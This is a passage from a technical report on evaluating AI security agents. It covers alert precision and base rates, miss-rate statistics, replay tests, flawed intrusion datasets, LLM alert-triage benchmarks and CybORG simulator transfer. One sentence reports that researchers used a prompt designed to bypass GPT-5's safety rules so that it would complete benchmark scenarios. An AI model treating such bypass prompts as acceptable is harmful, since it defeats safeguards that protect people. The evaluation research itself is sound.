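Here *r* is recall, *b* is the base rate and *f* is the false positive rate, the share of harmless alerts that the agent flags. Raising recall to 100% would still leave precision at about 0.2%. For half of its alarms to be real, the agent would have to cut *f* from 5% to under 0.01%, or about one harmless alert in 10,500. In a test set where half the alerts are attacks, the agent would have a precision of 95% without any improvement. An evaluator who uses such a set should report *r* and *f* separately and recalculate precision for the network the agent will protect.

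*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) credits Axelsson with formalizing this base-rate problem for security more than two decades ago. It cites the Illinois study as modern evidence of the problem, as do Prinos and Brush.

The alert figures in the example come from that study and are less general than they appear when cited. Yang and colleagues counted 115.6 million alerts at one research center with an unusually open network, excluding alerts from EDR software. The daily average was about 134,000 up to August 2020 and about 25,000 from December 2020, after the center began blocking some attackers automatically. The example's 50,000 is a round number between those averages. The 0.01% is 1,114 of 14.4 million alerts, which is closer to 0.008%, and covers only the later period.

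Five real alerts a day is also a high figure. Without the database break-in, the center's later period contains 13 real alerts in 14.4 million, fewer than one in a million. On most days an agent there would have had no successful attack to find, so its precision would have been zero however good it was.

False positives are easy to measure because harmless alerts are so common. A few weeks on live data would give a precise estimate of *f*, provided the period includes maintenance and other unusual activity. At the Illinois center, scans for the newly discovered Log4j flaw caused large peaks in early 2022. Recall is much harder to measure because doing so requires attacks.

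### How many attacks it takes

An agent with a true miss rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of stopping all *n* independent attacks in a trial. If it does stop them all, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. That is about 3/*n* when *n* is reasonably large.

| Attacks, all stopped | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Time needed at five attacks a year |
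|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 1 year |
| 30 | 9.5% | 6 years |
| 100 | 3% | 20 years |
| 300 | 1% | 60 years |

An agent with a perfect year could therefore still miss almost half of all attacks. Showing a miss rate below 1% takes about 300 attacks without a miss, or 60 years. If the agent misses one, it takes about 470 attacks. Even the 227 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues had on record over 20 years would be too few. The same arithmetic applies to the agent's own faults, and a small trial can easily miss a defect that appears once in a thousand actions.

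These figures are optimistic because attacks are not independent. Intruders share tools and reuse methods that work. Of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues matched against the alert data, seven began with an existing user's account. An agent that misses one stolen account will probably miss others like it.

Statisticians adjust for this by replacing *n* with an effective number, *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), where *m* is the number of attacks in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. Suppose a trial has ten families of 30 variations each, and ρ is 0.5. The 300 attacks then count as about 19 independent ones, and the upper bound is about 14% instead of 1%. Adding an attack from a new family is usually better than adding another variation to an existing one.

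Even the corrected bound applies only to attacks like those in the trial, and the attacks an adaptive attacker chooses are not a random sample from any set the evaluator has tested.

Simulators can supply thousands of attacks, but chance still affects the scores. KEEP chooses its actions partly at random, and Rice and colleagues found that two runs of the same agent on the same 100 episodes could differ by 14.9 points. The top two agents on the challenge's leaderboard are only 4.65 points apart. If both vary as much as KEEP does, each would need about 1,400 episodes to reduce the 95% margin of error on the difference to 4.65 points.

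Running more episodes with one trained agent also doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP from scratch three times with a partly repaired version of its published training program and got results of −190, −219 and −317. Evaluating a training method therefore requires several separately trained agents, while deciding whether to deploy one particular agent requires many trials of that agent.

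### Attacks that nobody finds

The arithmetic so far assumes that the evaluator knows about every attack, which is rarely true on a live network. Four of the 11 known attacks at the Illinois center produced no relevant network alert. Account owners discovered two of these and other people or tools found the rest, but the number of attacks that nobody noticed is unknown.

Suppose 20 intrusions occur, the agent catches 10, and the staff later discover four of those it missed. The records show 14 intrusions and a miss rate of 29%, but the true rate is 50%. If the staff had discovered none of the missed intrusions, the recorded miss rate would be zero.

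A random sample of the alerts that the agent dismissed would have to be enormous to contain even one miss, because so few of them are real. In the 50,000-alert example, the agent dismisses one real alert every four days, along with about 190,000 harmless ones. Sampling helps more if analysts concentrate on rare alerts. In the Illinois data, the three machines in the later attacks all had unusual combinations of alerts, though three cases are not enough to rely on. Staged attacks avoid the problem because the evaluator knows when each one happens.

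Evaluators also need a rule for alerts without a known cause. Even with help from the center's analysts, Yang and colleagues could not explain 24% of the alerts from the later period, about 3.4 million. Some of these may come from attacks that nobody noticed, so an evaluator can calculate precision twice, counting the unexplained alarms first as harmless and then as real. The agent passes only if its precision is high enough under both assumptions.

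### Which version the result describes

A result applies to the version of the agent that was tested, so the evaluator should record the model, its settings, instructions, tools and permissions, and the detection rules that feed it. Small differences can matter. The same trained KEEP agent scored −187 when it drew its actions at random according to its policy's probabilities and −552 when it always took the most probable action.

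An agent that keeps learning after it passes its tests can become worse than the version that passed. Rice and colleagues continued KEEP's training in three separate runs from the same starting point, using the same attacker for training and testing. One run's average score rose by 70 points, while the others' fell by 52 and 124. Against a more damaging attacker, all three improved. It is therefore safer to let a copy learn in the background, freeze it at intervals, and put it into service only after it passes the same tests.

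Changes in the products around the agent can also distort a comparison. During their experiment with Microsoft Defender, Prinos and Brush saw new types of containment action appear without any change in settings. Containment events fell by 686 between the start and end of one trial and rose by 276 in another, although both agents had chosen the same three rules. Prinos and Brush attribute these changes to Defender's own automatic response, but in a simple before-and-after comparison the swings would have looked like the agents' doing. Testers can detect this kind of drift by repeating the do-nothing run between the agent's runs instead of measuring it only once at the start.

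The evaluator should retest after any change to the model, its instructions, its tools or its permissions, and after major changes to the network or the surrounding security products. A regular retest, perhaps every three months, can catch changes that nobody announced. For minor updates, a short test is enough if it combines a fixed set of attacks with some that the developers have never seen. If the results change by more than a limit set in advance, the evaluator has to repeat the full trial.

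Frequent updates make it even less practical to wait for real intrusions. At five serious attacks a year, an agent updated monthly faces an average of 0.4 attacks per version, so most evidence about what it misses has to come from attacks the evaluator can repeat.

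## Test on recorded attacks first

Recorded attacks are the easiest to repeat. In a replay, the evaluator runs the defender on a recording and compares its verdicts with what is known about the attack. The defender's mistakes hurt nobody, and the evaluator can test each new version on exactly the same events. Replay is also cheap. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) tested small language models on half-hour windows of server logs, and 100 runs of a commercial model cost less than $10.

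There is no need to run a riskier test on an agent that misses recorded attacks. Catching them doesn't prove that an agent can defend a network, because it may have learned only the peculiarities of one recording.

### How to run a replay

The recording may contain whole network packets, logs from individual computers, or alerts from other tools. Many datasets contain only flows, which summarize connections by features such as duration and size but leave out the content. An organization's own recordings show its real users and software but seldom include a serious attack. Most researchers therefore use public datasets, for which somebody built a test network, simulated its users with scripts, and attacked it.

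Someone then has to label each event as harmless or part of an attack. This is easiest when the attackers kept a list of what they did and when. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) used such a list in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* to test AIDA, a group of language-model agents that sorts alerts. They fed four days of recorded logs, in the original order, into Wazuh, a security monitoring program, which raised alerts as it would have at the time. They matched those alerts to the attackers' known actions and treated the rest as harmless. In a recording from a real network, any attack that nobody noticed is also labeled harmless.

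Next, the evaluator divides the recording by time. A trainable agent learns from the earliest part, and the evaluator sets its alarm threshold on the middle part and tests it on the last. An agent built on a ready-made language model needs a similar division, because its developers adjust its instructions after seeing how it performs. All the events from one attack must stay in the same part. Otherwise, the agent could train on half of an attack and be tested on the other half.

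During the run, the defender should receive events in order and see nothing recorded after the moment it makes its decision. Eilertsen and colleagues, however, gave their agents logs from 25 minutes before an alert to five minutes after it. A live agent would have to wait five minutes for the same evidence, and the example intrusion on the eight-machine network lasted only about eight minutes.

Finally, the evaluator compares the AI defender's verdicts with the labels, and does the same for the existing tools and a simple handwritten rule. The handwritten rule matters especially in a replay because many recordings contain a giveaway that a simple rule can catch.

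### Faults in the recordings

Public intrusion datasets have a poor track record. DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored an influential one in 1999. Researchers have long known that it is faulty, yet two datasets derived from it remained popular, according to *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (Flood, Engelen and colleagues, 2024).

CIC-IDS2017, which the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded on a small test network, became one of the most widely used successors. According to *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), later researchers found systematic errors in how packets were grouped into flows and how those flows were labeled, and released a corrected version. The corrected version still has few examples of some attacks. The same paper removed duplicates and contradictory records from it, which left 1.7 million flows, only 104 of them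 from web attacks and 36 from infiltration of the network.

More detailed recordings also have wrong labels. DARPA's later Transparent Computing program recorded which files and connections each program on a machine used. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) compared the most complete set of labels for these recordings with the official reports and found that several documented attacks were missing, including a phishing email with a malicious attachment. A detector that found that attack would have been given a false positive. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) excludes one group of these recordings because it could find no public audit of the labels.

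Artificial traffic gives a model shortcuts to learn. Flood and colleagues examined seven datasets by hand and found serious design problems in all of them. In CIC-IDS2017, for example, every denial-of-service attack, which floods a server with requests, hits the same web page. As a result, about 97% of the flows in these attacks return nearly the same amount of data, an amount that never occurs in the harmless traffic. A simple model with three features matched a neural network with 100 because both could detect the attacks by the size of that page. In another popular dataset, two technical fields are enough to separate hostile from harmless traffic with 98% accuracy, though neither is related to how the attacks work.

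New datasets have these flaws too. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (Roy and Minu, September 2026), one of the latest audits, examined 3.6 million flows from a network of connected devices. A single machine had sent 99.5% of the attack flows, excluding one type of spoofing. Each type of attack also had its own recording period, so a model could learn which days had attacks. Giving one model the timestamps raised its score from 92.6% to 99.3%. Removing the machines' addresses made almost no difference, though, so evaluators need to test each suspected shortcut by removing it.

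Some dataset faults, such as duplicate records, are easy to check for. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) reports that 54.8% of the 46.8 million records in one dataset are exact copies of other records. If an evaluator splits such data at random, many of the test records will also be in the training set.

A recording's age is harder to fix than its labels, because an old recording lacks current attacks and current software. The recording and published explanations of it may also be in a language model's training data, in which case the model can reproduce the answer without investigating anything.

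### How much the split matters

In November 2026, Campos's *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* measured how the split between training and test data affects a model's score. The score is F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. The best model scored 0.997 on a random split of CIC-IDS2017, with 70% of flows for training and 30% for testing. Campos then held out whole attack campaigns, so that no flow from a test attack appeared in training. The best score fell to 0.596, and that model caught only 47% of the attack flows.

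On the corrected version of the dataset, the best score with whole campaigns held out was 0.949. Bad data had therefore made the detectors look worse in this test, while the random split had made them look better. But each comparison changed more than one thing. Holding out whole campaigns made the test harder as well as cleaner, because some of the held-out attacks used tools absent from training, and Campos kept only successful attacks from the corrected data.

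Testing on a second network is a useful further check. When Campos trained models on CIC-IDS2017 and tested them on its 2018 successor, which contains similar attacks, one model detected 68% of the attack flows and another only 24%.

Even when whole attacks are held out, a model can train on later attacks and be tested on earlier ones. Splitting the data by time prevents this and shows how quickly a defender goes out of date. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, trained a malware detector on three months of files and set its threshold to flag 0.1% of harmless ones. Over the next 11 months, the share of harmless files flagged reached 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. Malware families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware. The detector caught 70% to 96% of these, compared with 97% to 99% of the known families. A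 random split would have put examples of the new families into the training data and hidden much of the decline.

### Three tests of alert-sorting agents

Three studies from 2026 tested whether language models could tell real alerts from false ones. Replay suits this task well because the agent's decision doesn't change whether an alert is real, so testers can check the decision against the recording.

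The simplest of the three is SIABENCH, published in March 2026 in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues). The agent receives an alert and a slice of about 10,000 recorded packets, and has to judge whether the alert is real. There are 135 alerts, 55 real and 80 false. GPT-5 was right on 98 of the 100 alerts from one dataset and 34 of the 35 from CIC-IDS2017. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, got 75 and 18 right.

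Only five of the 35 alerts from CIC-IDS2017 were real, and GPT-5 caught four of them. That result is compatible with a true detection rate from about 28% to 99%. Jajodia and colleagues took their answer key from the dataset's labels, so it may include some of the dataset's errors.

SIABENCH also includes 25 longer investigations, with 229 questions about what the attacker did. The best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, answered an average of 82% of the questions in each investigation correctly, but answered every question correctly in only eight. The exercises come from training websites that publish the solutions, so Jajodia and colleagues reworded the questions and renamed the files. They also tested some models on exercises published after those models' training data ended. GPT-5 answered 17 of 20 new questions correctly, close to its main result, which suggests that its score didn't come mainly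 from memorized solutions. GPT-5 completed all the scenarios only after the researchers used a prompt designed to bypass its safety rules. An organization that wouldn't do that should count refusals as failures. Newer models have since overtaken both, so the scores are more useful for illustrating the method than for judging current models.

AIDA had a harder task, because it received only the alert and had to search the logs for evidence itself. The October study used 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from an attack. Tsegai and colleagues first tried five common ways of organizing a language-model agent, all with GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. The best missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst 70.2%. Empty searches, which may just mean that the agent looked in the wrong place, explain some of these misses. An agent that searched step by step closed 98.6% of the attack alerts when its searches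 found no records, but only 30.3% when at least one search found something.

In AIDA, one agent gathers evidence and proposes a verdict, and a second challenges the verdict without seeing the first agent's reasoning. A third makes the decision, and must meet stricter requirements to close an alert than to pass it to an analyst. AIDA had an F1 score of 0.958, missed seven attack alerts (3.1%), and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

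A very simple rule does better. Two of Wazuh's alert types, both for failed web requests, account for 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A rule that forwarded these two types and closed everything else would have an F1 score of 0.99. This shows how easy the alerts in this recording are to sort, but the rule couldn't replace AIDA, because nobody could have written it without seeing the labels and it would be useless against a different attack.

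The 225 alerts also come from a single attack campaign, and 220 concern early scanning of a website. AIDA missed one of the two alerts about the intruder gaining administrator rights, probably the step an analyst would most want to know about. On a second recording from the same collection, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms. That is encouraging, but both recordings contain a far higher share of attacks than a real alert queue.

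Canale's November study did more to measure the harm from wrongly closing an alert. Canale simulated the logs of a large technology company, including drift in normal activity and harmless events that resemble attacks. A separate program combined weak signals into alerts, and a language model then decided which to close. Over a day and a half, the model received 59 alerts that contained evidence of an attack. The program had detected 39 separate attacks, some of which produced several alerts.

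| Who may close alerts | False alarms left per day | Attack alerts closed, of 59 | Attacks with no alert left, of 39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 32.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.7 | 31 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with limits | 7.3 | 17 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 | 12 |

Both models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also closed between a third and a half of the alerts that showed an attack. The last column matters most to the organization, because an attack can't reach an analyst once all its alerts are closed. In the third row, the model could close an alert only if it stated at least 90% confidence and the alert's risk score was below 0.9. With these limits, six of the 17 lost attacks kept at least one alert.

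A better arrangement sent high-risk alerts straight to analysts and gave the model cleaner input. In three simulated two-day runs with Gemini 4, the model determined what happened to 25 detected attacks, and none disappeared. An evaluator who stopped there would have reported a perfect record, but in three new runs, four of 23 such attacks disappeared.

Canale describes the simulation as favorable to the defender, because every system keeps complete logs and the identities in them match up. The result was much worse on a real recording, 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory that include an authorized attack. Canale's detection programs found the attackers' activity only once while staying within ten false alarms a day. That test covered the programs that raise alerts, not the language model that sorts them, but the model can't catch an attack that never produced an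 alert.

### A recording cannot react

Replay is a much weaker test for an agent that acts on the network, because the agent's actions don't change the recording. If the agent isolates the first web server in a recording of the example intrusion, the intruder still attacks the time server from a machine that should be offline, and then copies the database.

The evaluator has no good way to score this. If the evaluator stops the episode at the isolation, the agent gets credit for preventing the theft, though the intruder might have come back through the second web server. If the evaluator lets the episode run, the agent gets blamed for a theft that could no longer have happened in the same way. The recording also doesn't show the disruption from the isolation, because everyone in it could still use the website.

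An agent tested on a recording also can't get new information, because the recording contains only what the sensors captured at the time. For example, it can't get more detailed logging on one machine or find out from an administrator whether a port scan was theirs. A watch-only trial on live data has the same limit.

### Estimating a new policy from an old log

If the log includes a defender's past actions and their results, the evaluator can sometimes estimate how a different policy would have done. The standard method is importance weighting. It gives more weight to logged episodes in which the old defender happened to act as the new one would, and less weight to the others. With *n* logged episodes, the estimate is:

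estimated cost = (*w*₁*J*₁ + *w*₂*J*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*J*ₙ) / *n*

Here *J* is the joint cost of an episode, combining the attacker's damage and the defender's disruption. The weight *w* of an episode with *k* steps is a product of ratios, one for each step:

*w* = [π(*a*₁|*h*₁) / μ(*a*₁|*h*₁)] × … × [π(*a*ₖ|*h*ₖ) / μ(*a*ₖ|*h*ₖ)]

In each ratio, *a* is the logged action and *h* is everything the defender had observed and done before it. The top is the probability that the new policy, π, would take that action, and the bottom is the probability that the old policy, μ, would.

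Suppose the defender makes one decision in each of 100 logged intrusions. The old policy chose at random, isolating a machine 20% of the time and waiting 80% of the time. The 20 intrusions in which it isolated a machine cost an average of $2,000, and the 80 in which it waited cost an average of $10,000, so the overall average was $8,400. The new policy would isolate 60% of the time and wait 40% of the time. Each intrusion with an isolation therefore gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each one without gets 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The estimated average cost under the new policy is (20 × 3 × $2,000 + 80 × 0.5 × $10,000) / 100 = $5,200.

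The method works because the probability of any episode is the product of two parts, one from the defender's choices and the other from how the network, the users and the attacker respond. If the second part is the same under both policies, it cancels when the evaluator divides one probability by the other, so the evaluator doesn't need to know how the attacker decides what to do.

The evaluator needs to know how likely the old policy was to choose each action, and the log must contain whatever influenced those choices. If analysts sometimes overruled the old defender because of an unrecorded phone call, the weights will be wrong.

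The new policy must also avoid actions that the old one never took. Many security products respond to the same input in the same way every time, so most alternatives have a probability of zero. If the old defender never isolated a machine, the log contains no evidence about isolation, but the formula still produces a number. Suppose every logged intrusion cost $100,000, and the new policy would isolate a machine 90% of the time and otherwise copy the old one. Each logged episode gets a weight of 0.1, and the estimated cost is $10,000, as if isolation were free and always worked. A common variant, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of by *n*, gives $100,000, as if isolation had no effect. An average weight far from 1 is a warning sign, and here it is 0.1.

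Long episodes cause a different failure. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions at random at each of ten steps, and the new policy always picks the same one. Each matching step has a ratio of 1/0.5 = 2, so an episode that matches at all ten steps gets a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Any other episode gets zero. Among 1,000 logged episodes, the evaluator can expect about one match, and the estimate would then depend entirely on that intrusion. The chance of no match is 38%, and the estimated cost is then zero.

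Episodes can run much longer than ten steps. On the eight-machine network, a defender that acted on every five-second report would make 96 decisions in eight minutes, and a ratio of just 1.1 at every step would produce a weight of about 9,400. Capping the weights makes the estimate steadier but biases it. A model that predicts what would have happened can fill the gaps, but the result is then only as accurate as the model. Importance weighting is most useful for small changes to a policy that makes few decisions per episode and already varies its actions.

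The method can handle attackers who react to the defender, as long as they follow the same rule against the new policy as they did against the old one. Avoidant, the scripted attacker that leaves a machine at the first suspicious sign, reacts to decoys, but its rule never changes. If the logs contain enough episodes with decoys and enough without, reweighting gives the right answer on average. It also does so for an attacker that experiments during an intrusion and abandons whatever fails, as long as the attacker starts each intrusion with the same knowledge and habits.

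The method fails when attackers change their rule in response to the new defender. In the earlier example with 100 intrusions, suppose attackers learn that the new policy usually isolates a machine, so they stay quiet until they control several. Isolating one machine then achieves little, and the average cost of an intrusion where the defender does so rises from $2,000 to $9,000. The new policy now costs 0.6 × $9,000 + 0.4 × $10,000 = $9,400 per intrusion, more than the old policy's $8,400. The estimate from the log is still $5,200, and adding more episodes from the same period would narrow its margin of error without correcting it.

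## Test in a simulator and check what carries over

A simulator lets the evaluator test an agent that acts, because the defender's actions change what happens next, whereas a recorded attack plays out the same way whatever the defender does. The simulator represents each machine as a set of variables, such as which services it offers and whether the attacker controls it, and each action as a rule for changing those variables. The agent can cut off or wreck the whole simulated network without harming anyone, but how well the result carries over to a real network depends on how well the rules describe one.

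### CybORG and the second CAGE challenge

CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym, comes from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. It is the basis of the CAGE challenges, competitions in which researchers submit learned defenders. The second, CAGE 2, ran from April to July 2022, according to the group's *Call for Submissions* (2022). Researchers still use CAGE 2 more than any other version.

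*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023), the organizers' account, describes a network that supports a factory and has 13 machines in three subnets, or sections. The first subnet contains five user machines. The second contains three servers that support the users, plus the defender's own machine. The third contains three ordinary machines and the operational server, which the factory needs in order to run. The attacker starts with full control of one user machine, and the defender cannot remove the attacker from that machine. To reach the operational server, the attacker has to find machines, list their services, exploit a flaw and gain administrator rights, one step at a time.

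At each step, the defender can do nothing or choose one of five kinds of action:

- **Monitor** scans the whole network for signs of an attack.
- **Analyze** examines one machine closely.
- **Deploy decoy** sets up a fake service on a machine. This takes one step, and the attacker usually needs at least two to recognize the fake.
- **Remove** clears the attacker from a machine, but fails if the attacker already has administrator rights there.
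- **Restore** returns a machine to a clean state, even if the attacker has administrator rights.

The defender has 145 choices at each step because it can place eight types of decoy and must pick a target for every action except monitoring and doing nothing.

The defender faces two fixed attackers. BLine starts with knowledge of the network and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander starts with no information about the layout and tries to take over every machine in one subnet before moving to the next. A third program, Sleep, never attacks, which lets the organizers check whether a defender overreacts when nothing is wrong.

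The score starts at zero and can only fall. At each step, the defender loses 0.1 points for each ordinary machine under the attacker's full control, not counting the first one, and 1 point for each server. It also loses 1 point each time it restores a machine and 10 points whenever the attacker disrupts the operational server. An episode lasts 30, 50 or 100 steps.

These penalties determine what counts as good defense. Restoring a user's machine carries the same penalty as leaving it to the attacker for ten steps. No other action is penalized, so a defender could cover the network in decoys without losing a point. Almost all the submitted agents scored a perfect zero against Sleep, but this shows only that they didn't restore machines unnecessarily. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) notes that CybORG lacks some of the actions available to human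 defenders. In CAGE 2, for example, the defender cannot isolate a machine or block an address, so a good score doesn't show that an agent would use those powers well.

### The problem the agent learns to solve

Like the example intrusion, CAGE 2 is a partially observable Markov decision process. The defender cannot see the network's true state, *s*, so it chooses an action, *a*, based on what it has observed so far. The simulator then draws the next state, *s*′, and the defender's next observation, *o*, according to fixed probabilities:

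P(*s*′, *o* | *s*, *a*)

This is the probability of *s*′ and *o*, given *s* and *a*. "Markov" means that only the current state and action matter, not how the network got there. A reward for each step completes the definition of the problem.

Bates and colleagues describe the observation in CAGE 2 as a string of 52 bits, four for each machine. It can mislead the defender, because simulated users trigger false alerts and some attacks trigger no alert, so it helps to remember earlier observations. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an attacker controls a machine, and the machine raises an alert on 80% of steps if it is compromised and 5% if it is not. One alert raises the chance to 64%, and a second alert on the next step raises it to 97%. An agent that sees only the latest alert would treat both cases the same. McFadden and colleagues reviewed 66 papers on reinforcement learning in security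 and found that 40 at least partly failed to deal with incomplete information.

P includes everything except the defender, so the users and the attacker are part of it. If the evaluator replaces BLine with another attacker, or gives a server different software, P changes and the defender faces a problem it didn't train on.

### Why researchers use simulators

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of practice. McFadden and colleagues trained defenders for 2.5 million steps in MiniCAGE, a streamlined version of CAGE 2, and the agents were still improving at the end under two of the four training settings they tried. *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment on a small network of virtual machines in which each episode took 20 to 30 minutes. A million such episodes, run one after another, would take 38 to 57 years. Running many copies of the network at once would be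 faster but cost more.

Training is much faster in a simulator than on a network running real software. *CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates and colleagues, 2024) reports that MiniCAGE runs about 950 times as fast as the original CAGE 2 when it simulates 100 networks at once. A few researchers train on real software instead, as Du and Kiekintveld did on their eight-machine network. But according to Nyberg and colleagues, most projects that train defenders in a simulator never test them anywhere else.

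### Testing on the training problem

The CAGE 2 organizers gave entrants a network and a set of attackers to practice with, then scored each defender on the same network against the same attackers. The details of each episode varied by chance, but P stayed the same. Testing this way was fair to the entrants and showed which methods learned the problem best, but not how any of them would do on another network.

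It also favored agents built around the two attackers. The winning entry, which scored −54.57 in total, used one policy for BLine, another for Meander, and a selector to decide which one was present. That is a sensible way to win the challenge, but it leaves the agent without a matching policy for any other attacker.

Agents with similar scores can also rely on very different strategies. Kiely and colleagues found that one leading agent mostly analyzed machines and removed the attacker early, while two others relied on decoys. Each type of decoy works only on certain machines, so a change in the machines' software could ruin the decoy strategy while barely affecting the other. An evaluator has to look at what the agents do to see such differences. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) does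 this for two CAGE 2 agents by simplifying the record of states and actions and tracking the important events.

Testing an agent on the problem it trained on also hides errors in the simulator, because an agent that takes advantage of a bug loses no points when the test contains the same bug. Emerson and colleagues found that CAGE 2 mislabeled one decoy as another, applied some penalties only after certain types of exploit, and often failed to show attacks on particular machines to the defender. They think these bugs probably influenced the strategies that agents learned.

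Emerson and colleagues checked MiniCAGE against the original simulator by running six pairs of simple attackers and defenders in both, and the scores matched closely. This shows that MiniCAGE is a faithful copy, but not that either simulator resembles a working network.

### Changing the network and the attacker

Wolk and colleagues, a team at Apple, took second place in CAGE 2 and then tested their agents on three new networks that the agents hadn't trained on. In the first, they swapped the names, software and outgoing routes of four users' machines. In the second, they swapped two servers. In the third, they left every machine unchanged but gave the attacker extra routes from users' machines to the servers. The table shows total scores for three of their six agents.

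| Agent | Original network | Users' machines swapped | Servers swapped | Extra routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many models that vote on each action | −57.1 | −166.2 | −172.3 | −71.2 |
| One model trained on a series of set-ups | −69.9 | −131.9 | −132.4 | −87.6 |
| One model with tuned training settings | −73.4 | −95.2 | −165.6 | −74.3 |

The voting agent was the best of the three on the original network and the worst after either swap. (Its six published scores for the first swap add up to −140.9, not −166.2, but it comes last with either total.) A handwritten rule, which only restores machines, scored within a few percent of its original −824 on every network. It was much steadier than the learned agents but far worse than all of them.

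The swaps hurt the agent's performance because each bit of the observation refers to a particular machine. An agent that has learned which decoy suits the third server will keep using it after another server takes its place. Wolk and colleagues consider the swaps less realistic than the extra routes, because defenders usually know what software their machines run. That knowledge depends on an accurate inventory, which they acknowledge even sophisticated organizations struggle to maintain.

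The team then made Meander less efficient. The original never attacks a machine it has already exploited, unless its latest attempt failed. The new version, RandomMeander, picks any machine it knows about, so it wastes turns on machines it already controls. It did less damage than Meander against a defender that does nothing, improving that defender's score from −972 to −794. The restore rule's score also improved, from −193 to −175, but five of the six learned agents did worse. The voting agent's score fell from −19.5 to −26.8 and the tuned model's from −22.8 to −37.5. RandomMeander returns to machines the defender has removed it from, which the agents had never had to deal with.

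The learned agents still beat the simple defenders easily, and the voting agent lost only about seven points. But RandomMeander wasn't designed to find the agents' weaknesses, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much damage a capable opponent could do.

### Moving from simulator to real software

An emulator imitates a network more closely than a simulator does, because it runs real software on virtual machines. *CybORG* (Standen, Lucas and colleagues, 2021) describes a system designed to have both. Each action is defined both as a change to the simulator's variables and as a command that carries out the action on a virtual machine. In principle, an agent can train in the simulator and then run in the emulator without modification.

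In an early test, Standen and colleagues trained 21 attacking agents to take over a Windows server on a network of three machines, one of which was the attacker's own. All 21 learned to succeed in the simulator within ten steps. They then ran each agent ten times in the emulator, and 139 of the 210 runs (66%) succeeded. Because the test had no defenders, this success rate describes only attackers.

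The agents' results also varied widely around the average. Almost half the agents succeeded every time and four never did, so the 210 runs are much weaker evidence than 210 independent trials. One failed agent had never learned to route its attack around a firewall. Standen and colleagues think it had learned to rely on a detail of the simulator's output that the emulator didn't reproduce. They treated such failures as a way to find and correct errors in the simulator, and left training defenders for later work.

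Newer transfer results also come mostly from attackers. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) moved attack agents among four platforms without retraining them. Between closely matched platforms, the agents lost no performance. In a harder case, their win rate fell from 60.5% on the original platform to 45.2% on the new one. On virtual machines, the transferred agents behaved much like agents trained for that setting, with a difference of 0.085 on a scale where zero means identical. This is encouraging, but the scale doesn't measure how often the agents succeeded.

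Another approach is to derive the simulator from the real software. In *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents*, Li, El Rami and colleagues (2023) automatically generated a simulator from an emulated network and reported that agents trained in the simulator transferred fully to that network. This shows that the simulator was faithful to one network, but not that the agents could cope with a different one.

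Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, tried to move a defensive agent from its PrimAITE simulator to a system of virtual machines and physical hardware. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) briefly reports that the transfer had "some success" but was a significant engineering challenge.

### Common faults in published tests

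McFadden and colleagues looked for 11 recurring pitfalls in the 66 papers they reviewed. Every paper had at least two, and the average was 5.8. Five of the pitfalls concern evaluation and deployment.

| Pitfall | Papers that clearly have it | Papers that partly have it |
|---|---|---|
| No good case for reinforcement learning over simpler methods | 8 | 21 |
| Credit for the agent's learning that belongs to its tools or information | 15 | 18 |
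| An oversimplified environment | 12 | 15 |
| Assumptions that a real deployment could not meet | 10 | 9 |
| No allowance for change in attackers, software or networks | 23 | 13 |

A handwritten baseline addresses the pitfall in the top row, provided it gets the same information and actions as the agent. An evaluator can also find out how much the learning contributes by comparing the agent with a program that chooses among the same actions at random. When McFadden and colleagues tried this with an agent that disguises malware, random choices already worked well. In CAGE 2, random choices did far worse than learned ones, scoring −2,016 in the organizers' tests compared with −95 for a basic learned agent.

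An oversimplified environment can make an agent look much better than it is. McFadden and colleagues trained an agent to find flaws in websites. It found 88.5% of them when the sites accepted any input, but only 41.1% when the sites filtered out suspicious input, although its training had included both kinds of site. An evaluator who tested it only on the sites without filters would have overestimated its success rate on the filtered sites by a factor of about two.

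For example, MiniCAGE normally makes the unrealistic assumption that the defender moves before the attacker. Agents trained that way scored −17.2 in that order but −72.7 when the attacker moved first. Agents trained with the attacker moving first did well in both orders, scoring −15.8 when the attacker moved first and −21.0 when the defender did. At least for this assumption, training under the harder condition carried over to the easier one.

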